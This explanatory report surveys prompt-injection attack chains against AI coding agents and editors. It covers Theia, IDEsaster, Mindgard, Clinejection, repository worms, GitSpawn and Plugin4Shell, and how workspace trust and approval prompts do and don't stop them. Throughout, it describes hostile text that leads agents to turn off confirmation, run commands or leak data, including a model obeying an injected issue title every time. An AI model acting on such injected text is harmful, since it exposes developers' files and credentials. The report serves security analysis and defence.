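The approval option has weaknesses too. Theia had an approval step, but the attacker's folder could turn it off, and it never applied to images. Meta cautions that users may confirm a warning blindly. It also says the rule supplements ordinary security principles, such as giving a program only the access it needs.

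Counting properties for one agent in one session can also miss a chain that extends to other agents or sessions. One agent may read untrusted text and pass its conclusions to another that has private data. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), which describes a system for running agents on a small, secure operating-system core, therefore applies the rule to a whole team of agents and every channel between them. *SoK* (2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent systems, similarly concludes that security depends on whether a defence closes the whole path from the attacker to the harm.

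The two frameworks cover different chains:

| Chain | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Theia: a template or file name leads to a data leak through an image | Covered | Covered |
| Theia: a template or file name leads to a task that runs a command | Not covered | Covered |
| GitHub Copilot: hostile text makes the agent turn off approval and run a command | Not covered | Covered |
| Kiro: a directory name leads to a setting that sends data out | Covered | Covered |
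| VS Code's browser: a page in the project reads local files and sends them out | Partly, because the page does this itself | Partly, for the same reason |
| Hostile text makes the agent give the user a misleading answer | Not covered | Not covered |

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a similar problem in a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Its compiler, which translated source code into runnable programs, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

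The user had no permission to write to that file. The compiler did, but only for a different job. In Hardy's terms, the compiler was a deputy with authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart.

His solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and couldn't give it one for the billing file unless the user already had one.

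The comparison with AI agents fits well in some respects. Theia's agent had the user's permission to read files and run tasks, and an attacker with no permissions could exploit that by supplying text. As at Tymshare, each part worked as designed. But the cause of the confusion differs, and so does how well the solution works.

The compiler confused two sources of authority. An agent in an untrusted workspace has only one legitimate user, and *Silent Egress* points out that the uncertainty is about what that user wanted. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy more narrowly, as one that gives a user access to something the user isn't allowed to see. For example, an employee might ask for everyone's salary and get it because the agent can read the personnel database. Theia's chains fall outside this definition because the developer already had every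 permission the agent used.

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that programmers can fix the classical confused deputy problem but can only reduce the risk and impact of the language model version. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* sounds more optimistic. It says capabilities prevent confused deputies, including hijacked agents, but acknowledges that a capability can't determine whether a particular call is right and that some attacks involving payments get through its design.

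These positions differ less than they appear to. Capabilities can keep an agent from accessing a billing file it doesn't need. But if the agent's job is to pay bills, capabilities can't be used to determine whether the user wanted a particular payment.

### Why reviewers miss chains

Hardy also explains why nobody noticed the flaw in time. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmer finished it. It "became wrong" later, when someone gave the compiler permission to write in its own directory. The two changes were in different places, and finding the problem would have meant checking every case in which the compiler wrote a file.

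Code editors have many more features than that compiler, and different people are usually responsible for them. The person responsible for the chat panel may check that images display properly, while the person responsible for templates checks that a team can customise its agent. Both can do their jobs well and still approve features that together form an attack chain. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that complex systems often fail without any faulty component, because independently safe features conflict. It argues that the risk from agents comes less from single tool calls than from how tools and data combine.

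The same division can affect reports from outside. In November 2025 a researcher told Google that its Antigravity editor could leak data through Markdown images. Willison quotes the researcher as saying that Google knew of the issue and marked the report as intended behaviour. That was accurate for the image feature alone, since its purpose is to display images.

Often no company can review the whole combination, because the user assembles it. A user might connect one company's editor to another's model and add MCP servers from several more. Willison considers this the main problem with MCP, since each company can fix its own product but can't control what people connect to it.

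Agent skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes code that extend what an agent can do, raise the same difficulty. *When Safe Skills Collide* lists six earlier tools and studies that assess skills one at a time, and proposes checking all of a user's installed skills together. The approach comes from research on Android, where one study of 11,996 apps had to consider 13 million pairs.

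Checking pairs is a clear improvement, but it requires an accurate list of what each part can do, which *When Safe Skills Collide* acknowledges is hard to produce automatically. Checking pairs can also miss a harm that requires three parts at once. Theia's automatic command chains needed hostile text, a task and a setting that turned off confirmation. Any two of these would have looked much less serious without the third.

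### How severity scores treat chains

Severity scores also focus attention on single flaws. The scores in most CVE records come from CVSS, a system owned by FIRST, a non-profit organisation for security response teams. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) says CVSS is for rating individual vulnerabilities. It also lets analysts score a chain, but offers this as guidance, not as a formal metric. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) for the previous version gave nearly the same advice.

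An analyst who scores a chain should list each flaw's score next to the chain's score. The chain's score combines the ease of attack from the most easily exploited flaw with the damage from the most harmful one.

In FIRST's example, one flaw can do serious damage, but an attacker must already have an account on the computer to exploit it. The other does little damage by itself, but it lets a remote attacker without an account run code if a user takes some action. The second flaw gives the attacker the access that the first requires, so the chain is as easy to start as the second and as harmful as the first.

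One way to score a chain of flaws is to combine the conditions for exploiting the easiest flaw with the damage from the most harmful one. This suits AI attack chains fairly well, with the entry point as the easy flaw and the outcome as the harmful one. The Eclipse Foundation seems to have scored Theia's entry points in a similar way. But the calculation assumes that the first flaw supplies everything the second one needs. If a chain also depends on an unusual setting, the score could make the attack look easier than it is.

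Analysts can also score an entry point too low. FIRST tells them to count only the final result they are confident an attacker can achieve. If a flaw reveals an administrator's password, but the analyst doesn't know of anywhere the attacker could use it, the score should reflect only the loss of the password. This rule prevents wild guesses about worst cases, but an analyst who knows that file names can influence a model, and doesn't know that the chat panel fetches images, could follow it correctly and give the flaw a low score.

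Scoring a chain this way also requires each link to count as a vulnerability. Microsoft decided that the file-name problem Tenable found in Copilot Chat was not a vulnerability, and Google said the same about Antigravity's images. If every company involved thinks its feature is working as intended, an analyst may have no official scores to combine.

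## How many products were affected, and whether attackers have used such chains

Researchers who audited AI coding tools in 2025 and 2026 found attack chains similar to Theia's in most of the products they examined. There is much less evidence that attackers have used these chains against real developers. An audit can show that a product has a weakness, and a laboratory demonstration that an attack works under conditions the researchers chose, but neither shows that anyone else has tried it.

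### IDEsaster

Ari Marzouk, a security researcher, spent about six months testing AI code editors and published his findings in December 2025 under the name IDEsaster. The Hacker News reported more than 30 vulnerabilities, 24 of them with CVE numbers. The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. Marzouk said his most surprising finding was that several "universal" chains worked against every AI editor he tested.

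Marzouk divides a chain into three parts. First, prompt injection gives the attacker influence over the model. The agent then uses a tool that runs without approval, often one that writes files. Finally, an ordinary feature of the underlying editor reacts to the new file by contacting a server or starting a program. Earlier attacks typically used a faulty tool or changed the agent's own configuration, but many of Marzouk's chains ended in a feature unrelated to AI.

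The Hacker News describes three of these chains:

| What the agent writes | What the editor then does | Products named |
|---|---|---|
| A data file that refers to a remote schema | Requests the schema, which leaks data | Cursor, Roo Code, Junie, GitHub Copilot, Kiro, Claude Code |
| An editor setting that names a program | Runs the program | GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code, Zed, Claude Code |
| A workspace file that overrides other settings | Runs a program | GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code |

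These three chains account for 14 combinations of product and flaw, and 10 of the 24 CVEs. The total of more than 30 therefore overstates how many different mistakes the developers made, although each company had to fix its own product.

The repetition fits Marzouk's explanation that many AI editors share the same underlying software, and that their developers treated its features as "inherently safe because they've been there for years". Downloading a schema or running a program named in the settings was fairly safe when a person had to edit the files involved, but became dangerous once an agent could edit them on a stranger's instructions. Hardy's compiler similarly became dangerous after someone gave it a new permission.

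Both chains that run a program depended on the agent writing files without asking the user, which was the default inside the workspace. Anthropic addressed the Claude Code findings with a security warning, while the schema leaks in GitHub Copilot and Kiro received no CVE. Because companies responded differently, CVE counts are a poor way to compare products.

### The Mindgard audit and Takedown

In March 2026 Piotr Ryciak, who found the Theia flaws, presented Mindgard's wider audit at [un]prompted, a conference on AI security. Conference Intel's *[un]prompted 2026*, a guide to the talks, gives a total of 37 vulnerabilities across more than 15 vendors, including the makers of Gemini CLI, Codex and Amazon Q. Mindgard gives no total in its own write-up but says it found flaws in all the major AI editors and that companies had fixed only some of them by then.

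In *37 Vulnerabilities Exposed Across 15 AI IDEs*, Ugo Enyioha, a developer of the coding agent OpenCode, gives the same total of 37. He reports that Mindgard reduced the findings to 25 recurring patterns in four categories: code execution, prompt injection, data exfiltration and trust persistence (an editor continuing to trust something after it has changed). His account is a useful check on Mindgard's because the audit lists his product as affected and he accepts the finding.

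Not all 37 are attack chains of the kind described here. Mindgard's catalogue also includes "zero-click" flaws, which only require the user to open the project. Some of these run a command before the model has read anything, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would not prevent them.

The academic study, *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), is smaller but explains its methods in more detail. It covers eight widely used coding agents, four of them VS Code extensions and four built into their own editors. The researchers intercepted the messages between each agent and its model, then read the source code or reverse-engineered the program where they could. They withheld the products' names because some of the companies were still working on fixes.

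All eight agents had at least one entry point for indirect prompt injection. All eight also took rule files from the workspace, seven without telling the user. But the researchers completed a full chain in only five. Under default settings, they could run any command in those five and steal files from anywhere on the computer in four.

To count as a full chain, an attack had to cause serious harm without the user approving anything or taking any further action. The user still had to start the process, for example by asking the agent to look at a web page, and several companies rejected some of the reports for this reason, calling the behaviour intended. Lee and colleagues replied that developers routinely search the web and clone repositories. They left the rejected reports out of their final list of 15 issues, so the list partly reflects what the companies were willing to call a flaw.

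| Audit | Products | Findings | What counted as a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takedown (2025) | 8 agents, 5 with a full chain | 15 | A weakness in any part of the agent, unless the company called it intended |
| IDEsaster (December 2025) | All those tested | Over 30 | A flaw that helps an attacker leak data or run code |
| Mindgard (March 2026) | Over 15 | 37 | A flaw that leads to a leak, running code or escape from a sandbox |

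Adding these totals would be a mistake because the audits cover some of the same products, and other people had already reported a few of the issues that Lee and colleagues found.

The audited products were also not a random sample. Auditors choose popular tools with powerful agents, where a flaw is likely and worth publishing, and they can keep looking until they find one. An editor whose assistant only suggests the next line of code would probably be much less vulnerable. The choice of products matters less for someone who uses a leading coding agent, though, because the auditors tested much the same tools that developers use.

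Security firms also have a commercial reason to make the problem sound large. Mindgard ends its write-up by telling companies to test the behaviour of their AI agents, which is close to what it sells. This is more reason to doubt how the firm describes its findings than to doubt the findings themselves, because companies have confirmed and fixed many of the flaws, and university researchers with no obvious commercial interest found similar ones.

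The totals describe the products as they were when the auditors tested them. Installing updates promptly removes most of the flaws that companies have fixed, but last year's version of a product may still have nearly all of them.

### Laboratory demonstrations

Most laboratory studies measure how often a model follows injected instructions rather than how many products have a flaw. Success rates like AIShellJack's can show which conditions make an attack easier, but not how often those conditions occur in ordinary use.

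Some demonstrations come closer to ordinary use. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* describes research on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex, each running in its maker's GitHub repositories. In Anthropic's case, instructions in a GitHub issue could let an attacker run code and steal access credentials. Anthropic issued several patches and eventually assigned CVE-2026-54316. The researchers warned that other organisations could have the same weakness because the companies shipped similar default settings.

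These agents handled issues automatically, so no developer was watching a chat panel. By the August conference, someone had probably already used this kind of entry point in a real attack.

### Clinejection

On 21 December 2025, the developers of Cline, a coding agent, set up another agent to sort incoming GitHub issues. This agent used Claude and could run commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it by opening an issue. Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* explains how an attacker could have used it to take over Cline's releases.

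The agent inserted each issue's title directly into the instructions that Cline's developers had written for the model, so a malicious title could make the agent run a command on the server hosting it. That server shared saved files with the system that built Cline's nightly test versions. The nightly system held tokens, which work like passwords, for publishing new versions, and the tokens for test versions could also publish the ordinary version. Cline had recently announced five million installations.

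Khan tested the prompt injection on a copy of the repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 obeyed in every attempt. The same model had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5%, in the public competition described earlier. Khan doesn't say how many attempts he made, but the contrast shows how much the setting matters. In his tests, the attacker's text appeared among the developers' own instructions instead of in a document the model had been asked to read.

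He reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. After getting no useful reply, he published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the agent the same day and believed it had also replaced its tokens. But someone had deleted the wrong token for npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, and the exposed one still worked.

On 17 February an unknown person used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. This version installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says that it was available for about eight hours, that nothing else in the program had changed, and that the editor extensions were unaffected.

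The security firm StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in those hours, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Automated systems also download packages, so fewer than 4,000 people may have been affected. Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the overall impact was low, because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service. The attacker could have used the same token to distribute something much more harmful.

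It is less clear whether the attack needed prompt injection. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that the attacker exploited the flaw eight days after Khan published his discovery of it. Cline had already removed the vulnerable agent by then, so that sequence can't be quite right. The attacker more likely stole the token earlier and used it on 17 February.

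Khan's evidence supports an earlier theft. He noticed suspicious failures in Cline's nightly builds between 31 January and 3 February, and on 10 February he received an anonymous email from someone claiming to have working tokens. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* says that the attacker found Khan's test before he published it and then used the prompt injection to steal the credentials. Khan calls the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it.

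Prompt injection was therefore probably, but not certainly, part of a real attack that reached thousands of computers. Even with a model that followed the injected instructions, the attack would have failed if the two build systems had not shared files or if Cline had deleted the right token. The people who installed the unauthorised version got it by downloading an update from a source they had good reason to trust, not through their own assistants.

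### Worms that spread through repositories

Attackers have harmed many more developers with worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves. Most of the worms of 2026 belong to a family called Shai-Hulud. An earlier Shai-Hulud campaign leaked data from tens of thousands of computers, according to Conference Intel.

A typical infection starts when a developer installs an npm package that contains a worm. The worm steals the developer's credentials and uses them to publish infected versions of any packages they maintain. In 2026, several worms also began writing configuration files into the victim's repositories. When another developer opened one of these repositories, the editor or AI tool could run the worm again.

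This form of attack partly predates the involvement of AI tools. OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious packages, traces the method to PolinRider (also called TasksJacker), a campaign that used VS Code's task files and was active in more than 1,900 public repositories. The worm Mini Shai-Hulud copied the method in May 2026 and could write to as many as fifty branches, or parallel versions, of each repository. It also added a Claude Code hook, so it could reach people who opened the project in Claude Code instead of VS Code.

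The security company Akamai reports that the worm's hooks and tasks remained after a developer uninstalled the poisoned package. If the victim cancelled a stolen token, the malware deleted everything in their home folder. On 12 May someone released the worm's code publicly, so different people may have run later campaigns. By June, according to Hive Security, researchers were tracking a family of campaigns.

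| Campaign in 2026 | Reported reach | Part played by AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| SANDWORM_MODE | At least 19 packages | A planted MCP server carried instructions aimed at coding assistants |
| Mini Shai-Hulud (May) | 323 packages in the wave of 19 May | Claude Code hooks, in addition to VS Code tasks |
| Miasma (June) | 32 packages in a Red Hat collection at risk | Configuration for Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor, in addition to VS Code and package managers |
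| ChainDrop (August) | 444 packages | Opening a project in VS Code could be enough |
| testmetest (October) | 42 repositories with 11 owners | Claude Code, Gemini or Cursor, in addition to VS Code |

The Miasma entry draws on SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*, which found the same malicious program attached to seven kinds of configuration file. Heaton's *The worm you catch by opening a file* (2026) describes ChainDrop, whose 444 packages together had about two billion downloads a month. The figures for testmetest come from dasTECHNO's *npm-Wurm testmetest* (2026).

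These figures count packages and repositories, so they are a poor measure of how many people the worms harmed. A poisoned package may be online for only a few hours before someone removes it, and most of ChainDrop's usual downloads may have been of clean versions. The closest measure of harm comes from daily.dev, a news site for developers, which reported that the attackers behind Mini Shai-Hulud used stolen tokens to create more than 2,700 GitHub repositories. The number of victims is still hard to work out from that, because an attacker can create many repositories with one stolen token.

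Most of these campaigns involved an AI tool but not a language model. A Claude Code hook runs its command regardless of the model's assessment of the project. The worms put the same command in several places, including hooks and VS Code tasks. Removing the AI tools would have left fewer entry points, but the worms could still have spread through poisoned packages and tasks.

*SANDWORM_MODE* describes the exception, a worm that planted an MCP server containing prompt injection for coding assistants. The worm's developers evidently thought misleading a model was worth the effort. But the worm also stole credentials and spread by other means, so the number of packages doesn't show whether any assistant followed the injected instructions, or what an attacker gained if one did.

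The worms also don't fit well into a threat model built around unfamiliar repositories. A worm writes to the repositories of honest developers, whose colleagues may have trusted the folder years ago. This probably makes it more dangerous than a stranger's project, since even a careful user has little reason to check the folder again. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* identified five public repositories that were still distributing the malware through Claude Code's settings.

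### Why there are so few confirmed cases

None of these incident reports describes a developer who lost data because a hostile repository misled the chat model in their editor. Such attacks may be rare, or they may go unnoticed.

Such attacks would be easy to miss, especially if the data left through an image. Someone whose cloud account is broken into weeks later may have no reason to connect the break-in with a question they asked an AI chat about a repository.

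But many people are looking for such thefts. A security firm that documented the first one would get a lot of attention, and researchers have quickly found and published the worms. Nakibly and Babo searched GitHub and found real attempts at prompt injection, but only a few dozen. Their search couldn't cover private repositories or attacks hidden in source code, so it is only moderate evidence that attempts are rare.

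Anyone who can write to a victim's repository can add a hostile rule file as easily as a hook or a task. Most of the 2026 worms used hooks and tasks, presumably because these run the same command every time, while a model might refuse to follow a rule file. As long as attackers have such dependable methods, they have little reason to rely on a chain that works on a few percent of attempts.

That could change as companies block the easier attacks. According to Backslash Security, version 12 of npm no longer runs packages' installation scripts by default, but infected repositories can still run code through an editor or an AI tool when someone opens them. If editors restrict hooks and tasks in the same way, attackers will have more reason to try manipulating the model.

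## What workspace trust prevents and what it misses

Workspace trust is the main protection editors offer against a hostile repository. It keeps risky features off until the user vouches for the folder's authors. Theia's developers used it to stop all four of Ryciak's attack chains. It works well for someone who only wants to read a stranger's code, but it does much less for someone who wants an AI assistant's help with it, because in VS Code and Theia the assistant doesn't work until the user grants trust.

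### From a dialog to a banner

Before 2021, VS Code and its extensions warned about each risky feature separately. For example, the extension for ESLint, a linter, showed its own dialog because it could run code from a project as soon as the project loaded. Chris Dias compared this to Whack-a-Mole in VS Code's 2021 announcement of workspace trust. Each new danger led to another prompt with slightly different wording, and no answer applied to the whole folder. Version 1.57 replaced these prompts with a single question, whether the user trusts the folder's authors. The question is about the authors because the editor can't detect whether code is malicious, but the user may know where it came from.

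The team's first design opened new folders in Restricted Mode and showed a notification asking for trust only when a feature needed it. Testers ignored the notification, and very few granted trust. In user studies, people thought they had broken the editor and spent their time trying to fix it. So the team decided to show a large dialog whenever someone opened a new folder.

The easiest way to dismiss the dialog was to agree to it. In January 2026, after the security firm Jamf described attacks that relied on people doing so, developers debated the dialog at length online. Visual Studio Magazine quotes one developer who had used VS Code for years without knowing exactly what Restricted Mode was. Daniel Imms of the VS Code team defended the dialog, but agreed that people often open a folder only to read a log or make one small edit. He suggested that VS Code could open temporary and system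 folders in Restricted Mode without asking. He described doing the same for every folder as something "I highly doubt would ever happen", because it would confuse people.

Since version 1.126, released on 24 June 2026, Visual Studio Code has opened new folders in Restricted Mode, with a banner across the top from which the user can grant trust. Visual Studio Code (2026) described the change as "safer browsing of unfamiliar code", and GitHub (2026) summarised it as browsing first and trusting the folder when ready. Zed, another code editor, also opens new projects in Restricted Mode.

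The January complaints probably contributed to the new default, though Microsoft's short announcement doesn't mention them. The new default is close to the design that failed in 2021. A banner is harder to miss than the small icons the team tried then, but some people may again wonder why much of the editor doesn't work, and others may click the banner as quickly as they used to click the dialog. The change clearly helps people who ignore the question, because they now stay protected.

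### What Restricted Mode turns off

VS Code's documentation lists six kinds of feature that Restricted Mode disables or limits:

| Feature | What VS Code does in Restricted Mode | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents | Disables them | Any file could contain instructions aimed at the model |
| Terminal | Asks for trust before opening one | A terminal can automatically run code it finds in the folder |
| Tasks | Asks for trust before listing or running them | The folder's authors chose the commands |
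| Debugging | Asks for trust before starting | Debugging starts programs |
| Workspace settings | Ignores those that could be dangerous | Some settings name a program to run |
| Extensions | Disables those that haven't declared support for Restricted Mode | Many run code based on the folder's contents |

In Restricted Mode, the user can still read, search and edit files. An extension's developer can declare that all, some or none of its features are safe in this mode. According to the *Workspace Trust Extension Guide*, VS Code disables an extension whose developer has declared nothing, because this is the safest choice for the user. But a malicious extension can ignore Restricted Mode, so workspace trust protects the user against an untrusted folder but not against software they have already installed.

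Turning off agents extends workspace trust beyond its original purpose, which in 2021 was to stop the editor from running code from an untrusted folder. A README with a planted instruction contains no code, so an editor that blocked only code would still send it to the model. Imms made a similar point in January, saying that a malicious repository might now contain nothing worse than hidden text in a Markdown file.

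### Theia's fix, link by link

Theia's developers largely followed VS Code's model. Eclipse Theia's documentation describes what the editor holds back in an untrusted folder, and most of the restrictions correspond to a link in Ryciak's chains:

| Restriction in an untrusted folder | Link it cuts |
|---|---|
| The AI chat, code completion and other AI commands don't work | The model receives no request, so none of the four chains can start |
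| Theia doesn't load the folder's prompt templates | Templates as an entry point |
| Theia ignores the folder's AI settings and uses the user's own or the defaults | The setting that turned off tool confirmation |
| The chat shows a placeholder instead of an external image | Images as a way to leak data |
| Tasks don't run (since version 1.69) | Tasks as a way to run commands |

Theia also blocks debugging in these folders and doesn't automatically start the MCP servers they list. Ryciak's chains used neither feature, but both can start a program without involving a model.

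No restriction applies specifically to file and directory names, so only disabling the chat protects the user from instructions in them. The restrictions on templates, settings and images add little while the chat is off, but they are worth having because someone might later add an AI feature and forget to disable it in untrusted folders. That feature could not load a hostile template or fetch an image from an attacker's server.

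However, Theia lifts all of these protections as soon as the user trusts the folder. A hostile folder can then supply templates and settings again, its file names reach the model, and the chat fetches external images. The fix stops the attacks Ryciak described, in which the user never trusted the folder, but the same features can still be combined in any trusted folder.

EclipseSource explains that Theia keeps its AI views visible so that users can discover them, and the disabled chat panel has a button that opens the trust settings. This is helpful, but it means many people will decide whether to trust a folder while trying to ask a question about it.

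Theia's support for workspace trust is incomplete, according to its documentation. Theia loads extensions that declare only limited support for Restricted Mode as if they had declared full support, and it also loads extensions that declare nothing, which VS Code would disable. A few other parts of the editor may not apply workspace trust restrictions yet. The status bar lists the restrictions active in a particular build, which is useful because companies that make their own editors from Theia may include different parts.

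Theia 1.72, announced on 15 June 2026, added a setting that lets agents read chosen folders outside the workspace (Helming, Koegel and Langer, 2026, *Eclipse Theia 1.72 Release*). If a project could change this setting, its author could decide which of the user's other files an agent may read. The developers applied the existing trust rule to the setting from the start, so Theia ignores a project's value for it unless the user has trusted the project.

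The same release made tools require confirmation by default, instead of always allowing them to run. Some tools, such as the one that runs shell commands, had always required it. Ryciak's command chains needed a setting that turned confirmation off, so running a task presumably required confirmation too. Unlike workspace trust, this change also protects people in folders they have already trusted.

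### Checks that come too late

Restricted Mode can stop only what a program does after it checks whether the workspace is trusted. On 1 September 2026, the security firm Manifold Security published GitSpawn, a set of eight flaws in seven AI agents that run in a terminal. In some of these flaws, the agent checked for trust too late.

When one of these agents starts, it uses Git to check which version of the project the user is working on and which files have changed. *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* (Blake, 2026) calls these routine startup checks. But Git reads part of its configuration from the project folder, and some of its legitimate settings name a program for Git to run. The checks could therefore start a program chosen by whoever had prepared the folder. That program ran with the user's permissions, outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval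 prompt. A model more resistant to manipulation would not have helped, because the model was not involved.

*The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) reports when this happened in four of the products. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, the program could run before the user accepted the trust prompt. In Qwen Code it could run before the user had signed in, and in Grok Build it ran on the first keystroke.

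The attack didn't work through cloning, the usual way to get a stranger's code from GitHub, because cloning doesn't copy this part of a repository's Git configuration. The victim had to receive the complete folder some other way, such as in a zip file or on a shared drive. A client or supposed employer could send such an archive, and the recipient might well ask an agent to explain it.

The makers responded very differently, according to paddo (2026), in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*:

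| Agent | Response to Manifold | Status in early September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Published three CVEs | Fixed |
| Goose | Acknowledged the flaw, which received a CVE | Fixed |
| Cursor | Closed the report as a duplicate | Fixed |
| Claude Code | Closed both reports as duplicates | One flaw fixed, the other open |
| Qwen Code | Accepted the report | Not fixed |
| Grok Build | Closed the report as a duplicate of one it had labelled "informative" | Not fixed |
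| Hermes Agent | Had not assessed the report after six contacts | Not fixed |

The duplicates show that other researchers had found the same flaws independently. The general problem was also years old. VS Code fixed its version in 2021 by not running Git until the user trusts the folder, and JetBrains fixed its own in 2022.

Claude Code's history suggests why VS Code's approach is better. The security company Sonar described one of these flaws in April 2026, after Anthropic had fixed it. Manifold reported the same weakness in June, and Anthropic fixed it again. In July, Manifold found a related flaw in a newer feature that sends code for review in the cloud. Paddo says the flaws recur because Anthropic removes dangerous Git settings separately in each place where Claude Code runs Git, so the developers of every new feature have to remember to do the same. With VS Code's rule, they would only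 have to remember not to run Git before the user trusts the workspace. Paddo also tested a slightly newer version of Claude Code and found the first flaw fixed, but could not test the other.

Even a well-placed trust prompt needs a person to answer it. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* describes a flaw that let a cloned repository run code after one keypress on a developer's computer, and with no keypress on an automated build server, where nobody is watching.

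Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) reports tests in which a project, once trusted, ran its own code before the user had typed anything. Codex started an MCP server listed in the project's configuration, and a project setting made Claude Code's startup checks use a program from the project. Neither case involved the model or an approval prompt. Datadog advises users to treat trusting a project like running its setup script.

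### Reviewed code and loaded code

Reviewing something before trusting it protects a user only if the software then loads the same thing. In September 2026, four leading coding agents turned out not to guarantee this for plugins.

A plugin is a package of tools and instructions that a user adds to an agent, usually from an online marketplace. Marketplaces "pin" each plugin to one version by recording its commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies an exact snapshot of the code. Pinning is meant to stop a plugin's owner from replacing harmless code with malicious code after a review. Researchers at Air Security found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. The researchers called the flaw Plugin4Shell and published it on 17 September.

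Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code while "the pin still looks honored" (Digital Matters, *Plugin4Shell*, 2026). With automatic updates on, the victim didn't have to click anything (Sakis, *Plugin4Shell*, 2026). The attacker did need control of a plugin that people already used, which is much harder than publishing a new repository. But users had no obvious way to notice the change, and those who installed only reviewed plugins were still exposed.

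The simple fix was for the agent to compare the code it received with the pinned version and stop if they differed. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. As of 21 September, Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot, and Google did not plan to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

Checking the version would solve only part of the problem, since a plugin can depend on something outside its own code. Red Hat (2026) gives the example of a plugin that connects to a remote MCP server. Its owner can change what the server returns without changing the plugin or triggering another review.

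Codex's hook approval has a similar limit. Codex asks the user to approve each hook separately from the project, records a fingerprint of the hook's definition, and asks again if the definition changes. This stops a project from adding a hook without the user's knowledge. But according to Datadog Security Labs, the fingerprint doesn't cover a script that the hook runs, so the script can change while the approval stays valid.

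### What one decision has to cover

Workspace trust has the same problem on a larger scale, because a user's approval of a folder normally lasts as long as the folder does. Every later update from the project's authors arrives in a folder that is already trusted. This is convenient for a team, but it also let the worms of 2026 reach people through their colleagues' repositories.

Users can also trust a parent folder, which covers every project inside it, including any downloaded later. VS Code's documentation suggests keeping trusted repositories in one folder and unfamiliar ones in another. Dias and Imms both work this way, and it probably leads to better decisions than answering the same trust prompt every day. But if a user puts a stranger's project in the trusted folder by mistake, it gets full trust without a prompt.

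Trusting a folder's authors doesn't cover issues filed by strangers. An issue isn't part of the folder, and Restricted Mode is already off when the agent reads it.

The decision is also all or nothing. Someone who wants the AI chat to explain a function has to allow the project's tasks, settings and debugging configuration as well. VS Code's designers chose a single question because a series of smaller ones had annoyed and confused people. Imms adds that VS Code can't show the user exactly what trust will enable, because any extension can depend on it. Both points are reasonable, and approval fatigue is a good argument against more prompts. Codex's hooks approval shows that a tool can require separate approval for one dangerous feature without adding a prompt for every feature, but Datadog's researchers got around it through a feature that needed no second approval.

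People have to grant trust to get their work done, and this is the hardest limit to avoid. VS Code advises users to review a project for malicious content before they leave Restricted Mode. That is sound advice, but a developer who has just downloaded a large, unfamiliar project may want an AI assistant because reviewing it by hand would take days. The assistant can't help with the review until the developer trusts the workspace, which is the decision the review was meant to inform. Datadog considers the judgement hard and perhaps impossible, since a reviewer has to check everywhere an attacker could hide something, and any one of those places is enough for an attack.

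In the Contagious Interview campaign, which Microsoft has described, fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust a malicious project, and VS Code then ran one of its tasks. An applicant who left the project in Restricted Mode would be safe, but probably could not run the code and might expect not to get the job.

### Who is responsible after the user grants trust

Companies and researchers disagree about whether harm in a trusted folder counts as a vulnerability. Microsoft has often said it doesn't, and gave workspace trust as a reason for rejecting both Tenable's report on file names and the report on VS Code's built-in browser.

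Imms argued for this position in January. He said that VS Code is a tool for running code, that the dialog warns people of this in its first sentence, and that "at a certain point, it's really on the user" to take the warning seriously. Dias had written in 2021 that contributing to a project inherently requires trusting its authors, because installing, building and testing the project all run their code. A company could hardly offer a build button if it had to treat every such case as a flaw.

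Other companies have used similar reasoning. Kwon's *It's not a bug, it's spec* describes an attack that makes an agent rewrite its own list of MCP servers. Kwon reports that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft declined to issue CVEs for their tools because the change requires the user's explicit permission. He objects that, in practice, installing the editor often counts as giving that permission.

Companies don't always agree on what counts as a vulnerability. Wiz reported a flaw called GhostApproval to the makers of six coding assistants. It could allow a malicious repository to lead an agent to act outside its workspace. According to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers*, Amazon, Cursor and Google rated it high or critical and fixed it. There was no sign that anyone had used it in a real attack.

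The companies' argument is strongest for features that obviously run the project's code. Someone who trusts a folder and presses the build button has accepted that risk. The argument is much weaker when a user asks a question and the chat panel sends a password to a stranger's server, because trusting people to write code gives the user no reason to expect this. A clearer warning would help a little. Theia's trust dialog used to say that the feature was under development, but since version 1.72 it has explained what the user is allowing and what Restricted Mode turns off.

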